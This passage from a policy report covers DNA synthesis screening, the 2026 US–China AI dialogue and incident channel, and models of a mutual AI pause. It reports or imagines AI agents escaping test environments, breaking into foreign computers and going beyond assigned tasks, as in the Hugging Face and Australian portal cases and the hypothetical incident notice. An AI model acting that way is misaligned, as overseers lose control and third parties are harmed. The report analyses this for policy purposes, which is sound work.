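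Tightening the rules for the ten careful suppliers would help little. If each of them caught 99 per cent of bad orders, the chance that all twelve attempts fail would rise from 0.15 to only 0.23. Bringing the two lax suppliers up to 95 per cent instead would raise it to 0.54. If the lax suppliers are in the other country, a government gains more from stricter rules there than from stricter rules at home.

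Sharing refusals would bring a further gain. If the first supplier to refuse an order warns the others, and they all recognise the buyer and refuse too, the attacker's only real chance is the first supplier it approaches. The table shows how much depends on who takes part.

| Arrangement | Chance that every attempt fails |
|---|---|
| Ten careful suppliers, no sharing | 60% |
| Ten careful and two lax suppliers, no sharing | 15% |
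| Ten careful suppliers that share refusals | 95% |
| The same ten share, but two lax suppliers stay outside | 24% |
| All twelve share, and the attacker starts with a lax one | 50% |
| All twelve share, and the attacker chooses the first at random | 88% |

If the ten careful suppliers share refusals but the two lax ones do not join, most of the benefit disappears.

An attacker who knows which suppliers are lax does much better than one who has to guess. Monrad and colleagues therefore want policies and disclosures to preserve "strategic ambiguity" about which suppliers might let a dangerous order through. The same ambiguity makes it harder for rivals to reassure each other. A public ranking of suppliers would let Washington and Beijing check each other's progress, but it would also show attackers which suppliers are lax.

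Real suppliers' mistakes are not independent, unlike those in the example. Many suppliers use similar lists and software, so a sequence that one misses may get past the others too. An attacker whose first order fails therefore gains less from trying again elsewhere, but sharing refusals does not fix a weakness that every supplier has. Suppliers would also fail to recognise some buyers, so sharing would achieve less than the table suggests.

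Parallel rules cannot get warnings about refused orders from one country's suppliers to the other's. Under NSTM-6, verified screening services will report flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI, and China could require reports to its own police, but a supplier in Shenzhen would still not hear about a refusal in San Francisco. To exchange warnings, the two sides would have to agree on what counts as a refusal and how to clear a scientist refused by mistake. They would also have to keep attackers and commercial rivals from reading the warnings. China's Data Security Law also bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign law-enforcement bodies without official approval. Companies could set up a limited exchange among themselves, but Chinese members would probably want Beijing's consent first.

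### Common standards without a treaty

Suppliers in both countries can still adopt the same screening method. The International Organization for Standardization, to which both countries' national standards bodies belong, published ISO 20688-2 in 2024. It sets requirements for making synthetic genes, including biosecurity screening. The standard is voluntary, but a government or a large customer can require suppliers to follow it, and an auditor can check a supplier in either country against the same text. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) recommends that American policy align with ISO standards.

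The industry's own rules are older. The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing* recounts that leading suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 because the government had given them no specific guidance. They agreed on a common screening protocol and updated it in 2017, the year BGI joined. Enforcement is weak. Gammack, writing as the head of a member company, says in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that members have essentially asked one another to comply.

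The non-profit International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) offers suppliers a free screening tool called the Common Mechanism, and ChinaTalk reports that Chinese companies and experts have worked with the group. In 2021 Tianjin University, Johns Hopkins University and an international network of science academies produced the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, a voluntary code of conduct for scientists. The guidelines do not tell suppliers how to screen, but drafting them gave Chinese and American specialists practice in agreeing on a text when their governments had not.

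Trade might spread screening further than diplomacy would. Hopkins suggests that if the United States made screening a condition of market access, suppliers around the world could adopt it without any multilateral negotiation. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* makes the same argument about Chinese companies that want American customers.

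But the US government is weakening that incentive. Under the BIOSECURE Act, the White House budget office is due to publish a list of "biotechnology companies of concern" by 18 December 2026, according to Legal 500's *The Double Helix Bind* (2026). The Treasury has also proposed barring certain American investments in Chinese biotechnology. A Chinese supplier that expects to lose its American customers whatever it does has less reason to meet American screening rules.

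### Cheap for a country, less so for a company

A country gives up very little by screening. It does not have to slow its AI developers or reveal military secrets. Ordering DNA takes days while developing a drug takes years, so a short delay for the few orders that need a review hardly slows research. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank cited by ChinaTalk, estimates that every £1 spent on screening in the United Kingdom averts £3.50 in losses. The estimate depends heavily on a guess about how likely a catastrophe is, but screening would still pay for itself if the benefit were half as large.

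Restraint seems to benefit each government whatever the other does. ChinaTalk calls this "demonstrated cooperation", in which each side does what it already wants to do and gives the other evidence of it.

Suppliers face something closer to a prisoner's dilemma. Gammack complains that a company which skips screening may win the order that a careful company delays or refuses. Companies therefore have good reason to ask for a law that binds them all. A national law would solve the problem among domestic suppliers, but foreign ones could still undercut them. ChinaTalk estimates that about 34 per cent of the world's DNA suppliers are in China.

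ChinaTalk is more optimistic about competition, because companies with roughly 80 per cent of the world's synthesis capacity already screen voluntarily. It argues that the largest companies would avoid screening if it were a serious burden. But large companies can spread the cost over more orders, and the other 20 per cent of capacity may include many small companies. Capacity is also a poor measure of safety, because an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't screen. Monrad and colleagues count companies instead of capacity, and want more than 80 per cent of those selling synthetic DNA or benchtop machines to screen orders and customers by 2030.

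Outsiders can observe screening better than most safeguards. An official or journalist can place a harmless test order and see how the supplier responds, and journalists have exposed suppliers that shipped material with little scrutiny. Such a test does not reveal what a government orders for its own laboratories. As with the Biological Weapons Convention, a state that wanted a secret weapons programme could supply itself, so screening protects against criminals and terrorists far more than against the rival state.

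The American rules are less certain to last than their low cost would suggest. The White House ordered its 2024 framework replaced after barely a year, then took 18 months to replace it. NSTM-6 is also executive policy, so the next president could rewrite it. No foreign government caused the 18-month gap, and a domestic statute would do more than a treaty to prevent another.

### What a formal agreement could add

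An agreement would be most useful in countries that have not yet acted. Hopkins notes that Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are developing their own measures. Australian permits for imported DNA did not require screening when campaigners wrote to the country's agriculture minister in May 2026. If the United States and China both closed their gaps, an attacker could turn to a supplier in a third country.

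The two governments could write a minimum standard that other countries could join, and fund those that lack the expertise to meet it. They could also agree to refuse DNA from suppliers that do not meet the standard. Either government could impose such a ban alone, but a supplier might accept losing one market more easily than losing both. The Hindustan Times article suggests that India could maintain screening systems affordably for laboratories across the Global South. This might be more welcome than a rule from Washington and Beijing.

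An agreement could also authorise joint tests of suppliers' screening. American investigators who secretly tested Chinese suppliers might break Chinese law, and the Chinese government might see the orders as spying. With consent, both countries could send the same harmless test orders to a random sample of suppliers. They could share the overall results but keep company names secret, so that an attacker would not learn which suppliers were lax. Each government would then know whether the other's rules worked.

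Benchtop synthesisers are harder to screen because the laboratory makes the DNA itself. NSTM-6 requires new machines to refuse any job that a verified screening service has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. It covers only future purchases by federally funded buyers. Manufacturers may offer to trade in or buy back older machines, according to 王, but do not have to. ChinaTalk points out that the machines are still far from printing a pathogen on demand, so governments have some time to act.

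A manufacturer in either country could sell machines without such locks to laboratories anywhere else. The United States and China could agree to require locks on all exports, but they would also have to decide who runs the screening service. Neither Chinese laboratories nor American companies would want to send unpublished designs to a server in the other country. Each government could test and recognise the other's services, or the two could approve software that checks sequences inside the machine. Older machines without locks would stay in use unless someone paid their owners to replace them.

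## The US–China AI dialogue of 2026

In 2026 the governments of the United States and China started official talks on the dangers of AI, though they have no agreement on DNA screening or on testing AI models. By early December they had promised each other a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. American officials also spoke of an understanding about military AI. None of this is legally binding, and neither government has published much about how any of it would work.

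### From Lima to Washington

The first steps came under the previous American president, Joe Biden. Diplomats from the two countries discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Some retellings go further, such as AI Prompt Packs' blog post *us china ai breakthrough talks 2026*, which describes a promise to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. The statement covered only the decision itself. A limit on command and control would be much wider, because it would also cover the sensors that detect a launch and the networks that carry orders.

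The limit on letting machines order nuclear launches required little of either side. Neither government is likely to want a machine to start a nuclear war, so both would probably have kept to the limit anyway. They also had no way to check each other, since a satellite cannot show whether a person or a machine gives a launch order.

According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side of the earlier US–China AI talks and treated them as a specialised channel for managing risk. China seemed to see them more as a way to stabilise the whole relationship, like past dialogues on climate. A government can suspend talks of that kind to show displeasure about something else, as China did with the climate talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan.

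Trump and Xi agreed to launch new talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Before the talks began, the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warned that the leaders' endorsement would produce "a channel rather than a process". To get further, each country would need agencies that could test models, define thresholds and follow up on decisions.

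The talks planned for September were the first official ones devoted only to AI since Trump returned to office (Chen, 2026, *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American side, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September and proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Bessent wanted more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world" (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). The proposal left out chip export controls, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Xi arrived in Washington three days after the meeting, and by the end of his visit both governments had agreed to set up a channel.

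### Two texts for one agreement

Each government published its own account. The White House released *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) late on 25 September, and Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reproduces its wording. The Chinese account appeared the next day in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The table compares the AI content of the two accounts.

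| Subject | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| The dialogue | The countries "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | The sides "agree on the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Its purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| The next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
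| Incidents | The countries "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | The countries "agree to establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
| The name of the technology | The leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" | No equivalent |

The American and Chinese texts are so similar that officials probably negotiated the wording together. In both, the governments promise only to exchange views, and they still have to set up the channel. The American text treats the dialogue as already established, while the Chinese text records an agreement to establish it. An October meeting would have met the American timetable but not the Chinese one.

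The difference in names could cause more trouble. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake". His officials use the term for AI in general, but many researchers use "superintelligence" for a system that would outperform people at almost everything. An official who wanted to avoid reporting an ordinary model's embarrassing failure could claim it was not an SI incident.

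Neither text defines an incident or names the agencies that would report one. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. According to the Chinese text, the two armed forces will also conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Officers could use that arrangement after an accident with a military AI system, although the text does not mention this.

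In a November speech, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). But VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported that the channel was still not operating in mid-November and that communication relied largely on direct contact between senior officials.

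Competition continued alongside these preparations. Days before the next summit, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration promising to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. Mao Ning, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, replied that Beijing opposed closed and exclusive groupings.

### Three accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He also said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

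A rule about "any military decisions" would cover more than one about "major military actions". A ship's defence system that automatically fires at an incoming missile makes a military decision but does not start a major military action, so the first rule might force both navies to change how they use such systems, while the second probably would not. "Involved" is vague too, since an officer who approves a list of targets in a few seconds is involved without exercising much judgement. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, warned that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

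The Chinese account of the meeting does not mention military decisions. In Xinhua's readout, Xi called on the two countries to communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI security risks and keep AI under human control at all times. Trump named superintelligence, along with farm products and energy, as an area for closer cooperation. Xi's remark about human control is compatible with what Bessent reported, but it is weak evidence of a new military commitment because, according to Xinhua, Xi had already spoken of human control at the White House in September.

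According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks included the military agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that more than a week later, neither side had explained how the agreement would work. The 2024 promise covered only nuclear weapons, but both governments published it. If China later used an autonomous weapon that Washington thought the agreement ruled out, American officials would have only Bessent's interview to cite.

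Trump gave a different account. On the day of the meeting he told NBC that he and Xi had agreed that some minimum limits would be good but had not discussed definitions, according to 張 in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事* ("Trump: discussed AI with President Xi, both agree that some limits are a good thing"). On 20 November he told reporters that "we're going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he did not explain what the guardrails would contain or when the governments would negotiate them.

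The promise was surprising because Trump had just told the APEC summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted the two leaders' approaches. Trump may object to rules written by an international body but accept limits that he and Xi set themselves. He was also under pressure at home, where growing technology outages had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. Beijing would still have trouble planning around his promise, because "anything to control" the technology could easily include guardrails.

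It is also unclear from the public accounts whether the dialogue's promised November exchange took place. Neither Xinhua's readout nor the report of Bessent's interview mentions a separate session, so the leaders' conversation may have been the exchange.

Trump and Xi could settle some of this at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump has told Fox News that Xi plans to attend, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* ("Trump said that Xi Jinping will attend the G20 summit in Miami"). AI is one of the summit's main subjects, but NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* describes an agenda centred on innovation and deregulation. The two leaders also have to finish a tariff deal before their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections, after which Trump may find promises harder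 to keep, according to an analyst quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

### Acting in parallel

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, had argued in July for lower expectations of the talks. Under his "AI safety in parallel", each country reduces the risks of its own AI to protect its own security, whatever the other does. Each government would make the most important decisions domestically. The talks would help each side make its systems safer and give it some idea of the other's precautions.

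Sheehan thinks the most valuable subject would be how to test models for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or deliberately evading human control. Knowing how to test for an ability can help a developer build it, so he would share only what improves safety much more than capability. For example, he would want even an adversary to adopt a technique that makes a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable. If direct technical exchanges proved too risky, officials could discuss their general approach to testing instead.

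Sheehan does not expect the two governments to trust each other. If Chinese officials said they took a risk "very seriously", the Americans could not rely on that, but they could ask how the Chinese tested for it. The answers would often show whether anyone had thought seriously about the problem. He wants talks to build each side's confidence in the other's understanding of AI, which is easier to judge in conversation than its intentions. Officials can still understand a danger and decide that winning the race is worth the risk. Sheehan accepts this, and would combine what officials learn in the talks with an analysis of the other side's interests.

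He also rejects any deal in which Beijing does more work on safety in exchange for looser American chip controls. He argues that safety requires sustained effort, and that a government making that effort only as a concession would do it badly. If Chinese officials wanted only a bargain, he would walk away.

GRIT and Sheehan's approach could begin with the same act, such as publishing a method for testing whether a model evades human control. Under GRIT, Washington would publish the method to seek a response from Beijing, and would take larger steps only if one came. Under Sheehan's approach, Washington would publish it because safer Chinese models also protect Americans, so its next step would not depend on whether Beijing responded.

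Acting in parallel, however, cannot produce a limit that either government would refuse to adopt alone. A conditional commitment, in which one side promises to accept a limit if the other does, might produce one. Putin made such an offer when New START was about to expire, and proposals for a mutual pause in AI development have the same structure. The condition protects a government from restraining itself while the other does not. But the commitment has no effect if the other side refuses, and each side needs a way to tell whether the other is keeping its word.

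The incident channel fits Sheehan's approach imperfectly. A country that reports an accident gives away information and may embarrass itself, while much of the benefit goes to the country it warns. If each government acted only on its immediate interest, both would probably send fewer warnings than they would like to receive. A channel therefore needs some reciprocity, even if the governments make their safety rules independently. Sheehan treats binding agreements as a bonus and acknowledges that acting in parallel might not be enough, depending on how the technology develops.

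### Suspicion on both sides

When news of the planned dialogue broke in July, some Chinese commentators argued that the Trump administration wanted to talk because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times. They pointed to the AI partnerships that Beijing had just formed with 28 countries. According to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), Chinese officials and state-backed media in September dismissed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow AI development. They called it "fearmongering" meant to preserve the American lead, though their tone later softened.

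Chinese discussions also tend to link AI cooperation to technology access, while Sheehan wants to keep the two separate. A commentary from Fudan University on the May summit called advanced chips a critical foundation for AI and said that talks on export controls were drawing close attention. Xi told Trump in September that the two countries should use their respective strengths in AI rather than guard against each other, according to Global Times' *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-US relationship into action* (2026). He did not mention chips in that passage, but Chinese readers would probably have thought of them.

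The corresponding American worry is that Beijing will use the talks to stall. China could keep agreeing to more meetings while Washington held back new restrictions to avoid spoiling them, which would give Chinese developers time to catch up. There is some reason to think Beijing hopes for this. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero said that China needed to stop a "spiral of additional export controls" and that Trump was Xi's best option.

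If that was the plan, it had not worked by November. The Commerce Department tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The slow progress on the incident channel is also not good evidence of Chinese stalling, since Washington proposed the channel only in September and had not yet arranged to collect the necessary information from its own companies. Delay does little harm to the United States as long as Washington does not give up other measures to keep the talks going. It would do more harm if officials in either country used the dialogue as an excuse to postpone domestic rules.

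### One incident notice

The channel's usefulness depends on details that neither government has published. A hypothetical incident shows what the two governments would have to settle. An American company is testing an AI agent that can find and exploit software flaws. The agent escapes from its test environment and breaks into computers in several countries, including those of a company in Guangdong that stores hospital records. Chinese engineers see an intrusion from American IP addresses and may suspect an American intelligence agency. Such an incident is plausible, since an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal in June 2026, according to ChinaTechNews.

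Washington decides to send Beijing a notice. The table shows what it might contain.

| Part of the notice | Example | What the governments must define beforehand | What Beijing could verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for the notice | An AI agent has entered computers in China without permission | Whether entry is enough, or only serious damage counts | Whether the intrusion happened |
| Times | The agent escaped at 15:00 and the company discovered this at 02:00 | Whether the deadline runs from the company's discovery or the government's | When the activity in China began |
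| Technical traces | Network addresses and stolen account names | What each side may keep secret | Whether they match its own records |
| Cause | An accident in a private test, with no government involvement | Who investigates before a government vouches for this | Almost nothing |
| Containment | The company has shut down every copy it knows of | What counts as containment | Whether the activity in China has stopped, but not whether copies survive elsewhere |
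| Request | Block the addresses, preserve the records and reply within six hours | Whether the receiver has to reply | Not applicable |

Before anyone can fill in this form, the company has to report the incident to its government. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* ("What an AI safety channel must include"), argue that neither American nor Chinese companies currently provide the information a channel would need. No federal law specifically requires American AI companies to report safety incidents, and the White House accord sets no deadline for doing so. The US government also has little money to check the reports it receives. The main federal centre for testing AI has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with nearly $90 million for its British counterpart.

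It is also unclear who would send or receive the notice. Bessent and He negotiated the idea, but a treasury secretary and a vice-premier cannot answer technical alerts at any hour. In China, several agencies share oversight of AI, including the Cyberspace Administration and the industry ministry. In the Slovenian version of their essay, published in Delo as *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* ("How the two superpowers could tame artificial intelligence"), Lee and Hedlin also point out that some of these agencies lack technical capacity. Many of the best Chinese specialists work at private institutes that have no power to demand a company's internal logs. Each government would need one office, open at all hours, that could reach its own companies and senior officials.

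The other difficulty is delay. The American company discovers the escape after 11 hours. Suppose its lawyers then take 24 hours to approve a report, federal officials take 12 hours to check it, and the White House takes six more to approve the notice. Beijing would receive the notice 53 hours after the escape. If Chinese engineers had spotted the intrusion after 12 hours, their government would have had 41 hours to decide who was responsible before hearing from Washington. A rule requiring an unconfirmed first warning within four hours of discovery would cut that gap to at most three hours, but it would produce more false alarms.

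Beijing then has to decide whether to believe the notice. It can confirm the intrusion but not that it was an accident, and a government caught spying would have good reason to blame a runaway agent. The technical traces help most. If Washington hands over the addresses and accounts the intruder is using, Chinese engineers can shut it out, which a real spy agency would be reluctant to allow. A detailed notice is therefore more credible, but it is not proof, because a spy agency could reveal some of its access and keep the rest.

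Washington has a reason to stay silent about an accidental intrusion if it doubts that Beijing will believe its notice. Suppose, for illustration, that the United States loses 1 point in embarrassment and exposed secrets by sending a notice, and 10 points if China retaliates for what looks like an attack. If Washington says nothing, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will trace the intrusion and retaliate, for an average loss of 2 points. A notice removes any doubt about where the intrusion came from, so Washington loses 1 point if Beijing believes that it was an accident and 11 if not. Sending the notice is worthwhile only if the chance that Beijing will believe it is at least 90 per cent.

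If China had an even chance of tracing the intrusion anyway, silence would lose Washington 5 points on average, and Washington would need only a 60 per cent chance of being believed. Better detection on each side therefore makes honest reporting more attractive. Governments are most tempted to hide incidents that the victim is unlikely to notice. The Soviet Union did not publicly acknowledge the April 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant until more than two days later, after a Swedish plant had detected the fallout.

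The governments may have other reasons for silence. A notice could reveal that an American company has a more capable model than Beijing realised, or show Chinese hackers which flaws the agent exploited. The company may fear lawsuits. If an intelligence agency was secretly using the same model, officials might not want anyone to look closely.

A formal agreement could settle the definitions and deadlines and require each government to obtain reports from its companies. As a partial precedent, Washington and Moscow agreed in 1971 to notify each other immediately of accidents that might detonate a nuclear weapon. Those weapons belonged to the two governments, whereas an AI incident would probably begin inside a private company. Lee and Hedlin expect binding, verifiable agreements to take a long time. Until then, Washington and Beijing could exchange the names of duty officers and practise with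 invented incidents. They could also report minor accidents routinely, so that each would have some record of honesty before it had to explain a serious one.

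## Slowing frontier AI development

The US–China dialogue does not commit either government to slowing frontier AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). A country can make itself safer by screening DNA orders even if no other country does, but if it alone stops training frontier models, it may fall permanently behind.

### The public positions

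Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, but not a halt to model training, on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued for it because AI systems increasingly help to build their own successors and because the agents that broke into Hugging Face had gone well beyond their assigned task. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he warned that within six to 12 months, similar behaviour by a more capable system could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities would greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on safety.

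Amodei proposed three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators permanent access, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, and their governments would then seek wider coordination, including with China. He added that a slowdown must not let China overtake. He therefore supports restrictions on chip exports, better protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of another developer's model.

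Bessent had already rejected a pause, saying "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause," according to NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*. The Straits Times' *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race* dates his warnings about losing the race to 8 September, before Amodei's essay. Three days after the essay appeared, he told a House committee that the administration wanted "the optimal growth rate" for AI. He also warned against letting the large AI companies capture their regulators, as Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China* reports.

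Beijing objected on other grounds. The newsletter essay *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes Global Times as calling the proposal an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Amodei's conditions partly support that charge, since he wants to slow frontier development while keeping China behind the frontier. Xi has called for human control of AI, but he has not thereby offered to slow its development.

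Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, dispute Bessent's premise. They argue that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and that an American race could provoke the competition it is meant to win. Alibaba's chief executive has announced a plan to reach superintelligence with over $53 billion in investment, which is some evidence against their view of China, but a company's plan is not a national programme. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether Beijing had a secret national programme.

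### How long a leader could stop alone

Bessent's argument depends on how quickly a rival would catch up. The economist Li Gan models this in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), with a follower six months behind the leader. In the model, the race starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader takes 18 months to get there at full speed.

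The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning that it learns from what the leader has already done. Diffusion supplies 81 per cent of its progress at first. When the leader halts, the follower has less and less left to learn, so it slows down too. In a simplified version with constant research speeds, it catches up after

T = ln(1 + δG/a)/δ

months. Here G is the gap in capability, δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and a is the follower's monthly progress from its own research. If diffusion supplies four-fifths of the follower's progress when the leader halts, δG/a is 4 and T is about twice the original lead. A six-month lead therefore allows a halt of about 12 months.

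In the model, a leader that spent those 12 months on safety research would cut the probability of a global catastrophe from 80 to 29 per cent. But some ways of slowing down make matters worse, as the table shows.

| What the leader does while the follower races | Probability of global catastrophe | Shortest catch-up time along the way |
|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 9.9 months |
| Pauses for 12 months and works on safety | 29% | 0 |
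| Spends 5% of its computing power on research and 25% on safety throughout | 41% | 4.5 months |
| Keeps researching at full speed but raises safety's share from 5% to 25% | 57% | 9.9 months |
| Makes researchers use an older model | 87% | 3.9 months |
| Slows down whenever the monthly danger reaches a ceiling | 97% | 1.5 months |

Without a rival, the last two rules would reduce the leader's risk from 75 per cent to 68 and 65 per cent respectively. But they raise global risk when there is a rival, because they slow the leader mainly near the end of development, when models are most dangerous. The follower then nearly catches up and runs equally capable models with weaker safety work. A government could therefore make the world less safe by adopting a sensible domestic rule.

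All these figures apply only if the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's programme, perhaps by intervening against it. If the other country also completes its programme, the 12-month pause reduces the risk only from 99 to 94 per cent.

### Why a mutual pause gets harder to keep

If both countries pause and comply, neither gains on the other, so they can pause for longer. In the model, a 36-month mutual pause lowers the risk to 2.3 per cent, again assuming that the first country to finish ends the danger.

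The difficulty is secret cheating, which becomes easier as the pause goes on because both countries keep installing chips and their computing power doubles every six months. If China were behind, a secret Chinese programme begun on the first day would need 12 months to reach the frozen American level. One begun after a year would need 8.6 months, and one begun after two years would need 5.7 months. America would have that long to respond. Inspectors who took ten months to find the programme would be in time if it began on the first day, but too late if it began a year later.

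Gan then asks whether both countries would pay for enough monitoring. In his example each gets 2.5 from a mutual pause, 1.0 from a race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. A country that cheats successfully gets 3.2. If the other side discovers the cheating in time, it restarts its own programme and both race. With p as the chance of timely discovery, cheating does not pay if

3.2(1 − p) + 1.0p ≤ 2.5

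which requires p to be at least 32 per cent. The shorter the response window, the more monitoring it takes to reach that figure. Neither country will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring, because beyond that it would do better in a race. With the monitoring cost that Gan chose, 1.5 buys a 32 per cent chance of discovery only if the window is at least 6.9 months long. The window shrinks to that length at month 18.9, after which the pause is no longer worth its cost.

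The next table shows what happens when he changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Last month in which both would keep the pause |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never worthwhile |
| The leader takes two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
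| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never worthwhile |

Verified safety research helps because it makes the pause safer, so each country has more to lose by cheating. The model stops applying at 31.8 months, since by then the scheduled restart would come before a secret programme could catch up.

These dates are not forecasts, because Gan invented the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration. The 12-month catch-up time is also an assumption, not a result. He took it and the six-month lag from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then set the rate of diffusion to match. He also treats any overtaking as decisive, although in his simulation a leader that waited the full 36 months would still finish first.

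The deterrence is also weak. A 32 per cent chance of discovery is enough to make cheating unprofitable on average, but a secret programme would still go undiscovered about two times in three, and a government that feared for its survival would want better odds. A more dangerous race does not necessarily make the pause more stable. When Gan puts the 80 per cent risk from his simulated race into the game, the leader at first prefers waiting to racing, so its threat to restart is not credible, and the pause holds only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

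His costs also include only the resources that monitoring uses, not the transparency–security trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. The general result is more robust. If computing power keeps growing, detection has to get faster every month that a pause lasts.

### When a state would stop for its own sake

Gan assumes that each country would cheat if nobody were watching. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when that assumption fails. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause, and a race carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. They set the value of winning safely at 1 and measure the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence, C, on the same scale.

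A rough calculation shows why C matters. Suppose a mutual pause leaves each state an even chance of winning safely later, worth 0.5. A state that breaks the pause is sure to win unless catastrophe strikes, which has a 15 per cent chance of happening, so breaking it is worth 0.85 − 0.15C. Keeping the pause is therefore better for the state if C is above about 2.3. If the risk of catastrophe were 5 per cent, C would have to be above 9.

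Roussel and colleagues find four possible situations, depending on C, the gap between the rivals, and the size of the winner's advantage. If both states fear catastrophe enough, each pauses whatever the other does. If they fear it somewhat less, they face a stag hunt, in which each will pause if it trusts the other to pause. If they fear defeat more than catastrophe, both race, most often when they are nearly level. In the fourth situation, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it, which is the outcome Bessent fears.

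The paper argues that governments are moving towards the first two situations because fear of AI is growing. It cites a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But the argument depends on governments being afraid of AI, and Trump and Bessent have mostly talked about the danger of losing. The model also implies that states race harder when they are more confident that superintelligence is possible. Rapid progress could therefore increase both the fear of catastrophe and the temptation to race. The paper had not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence.

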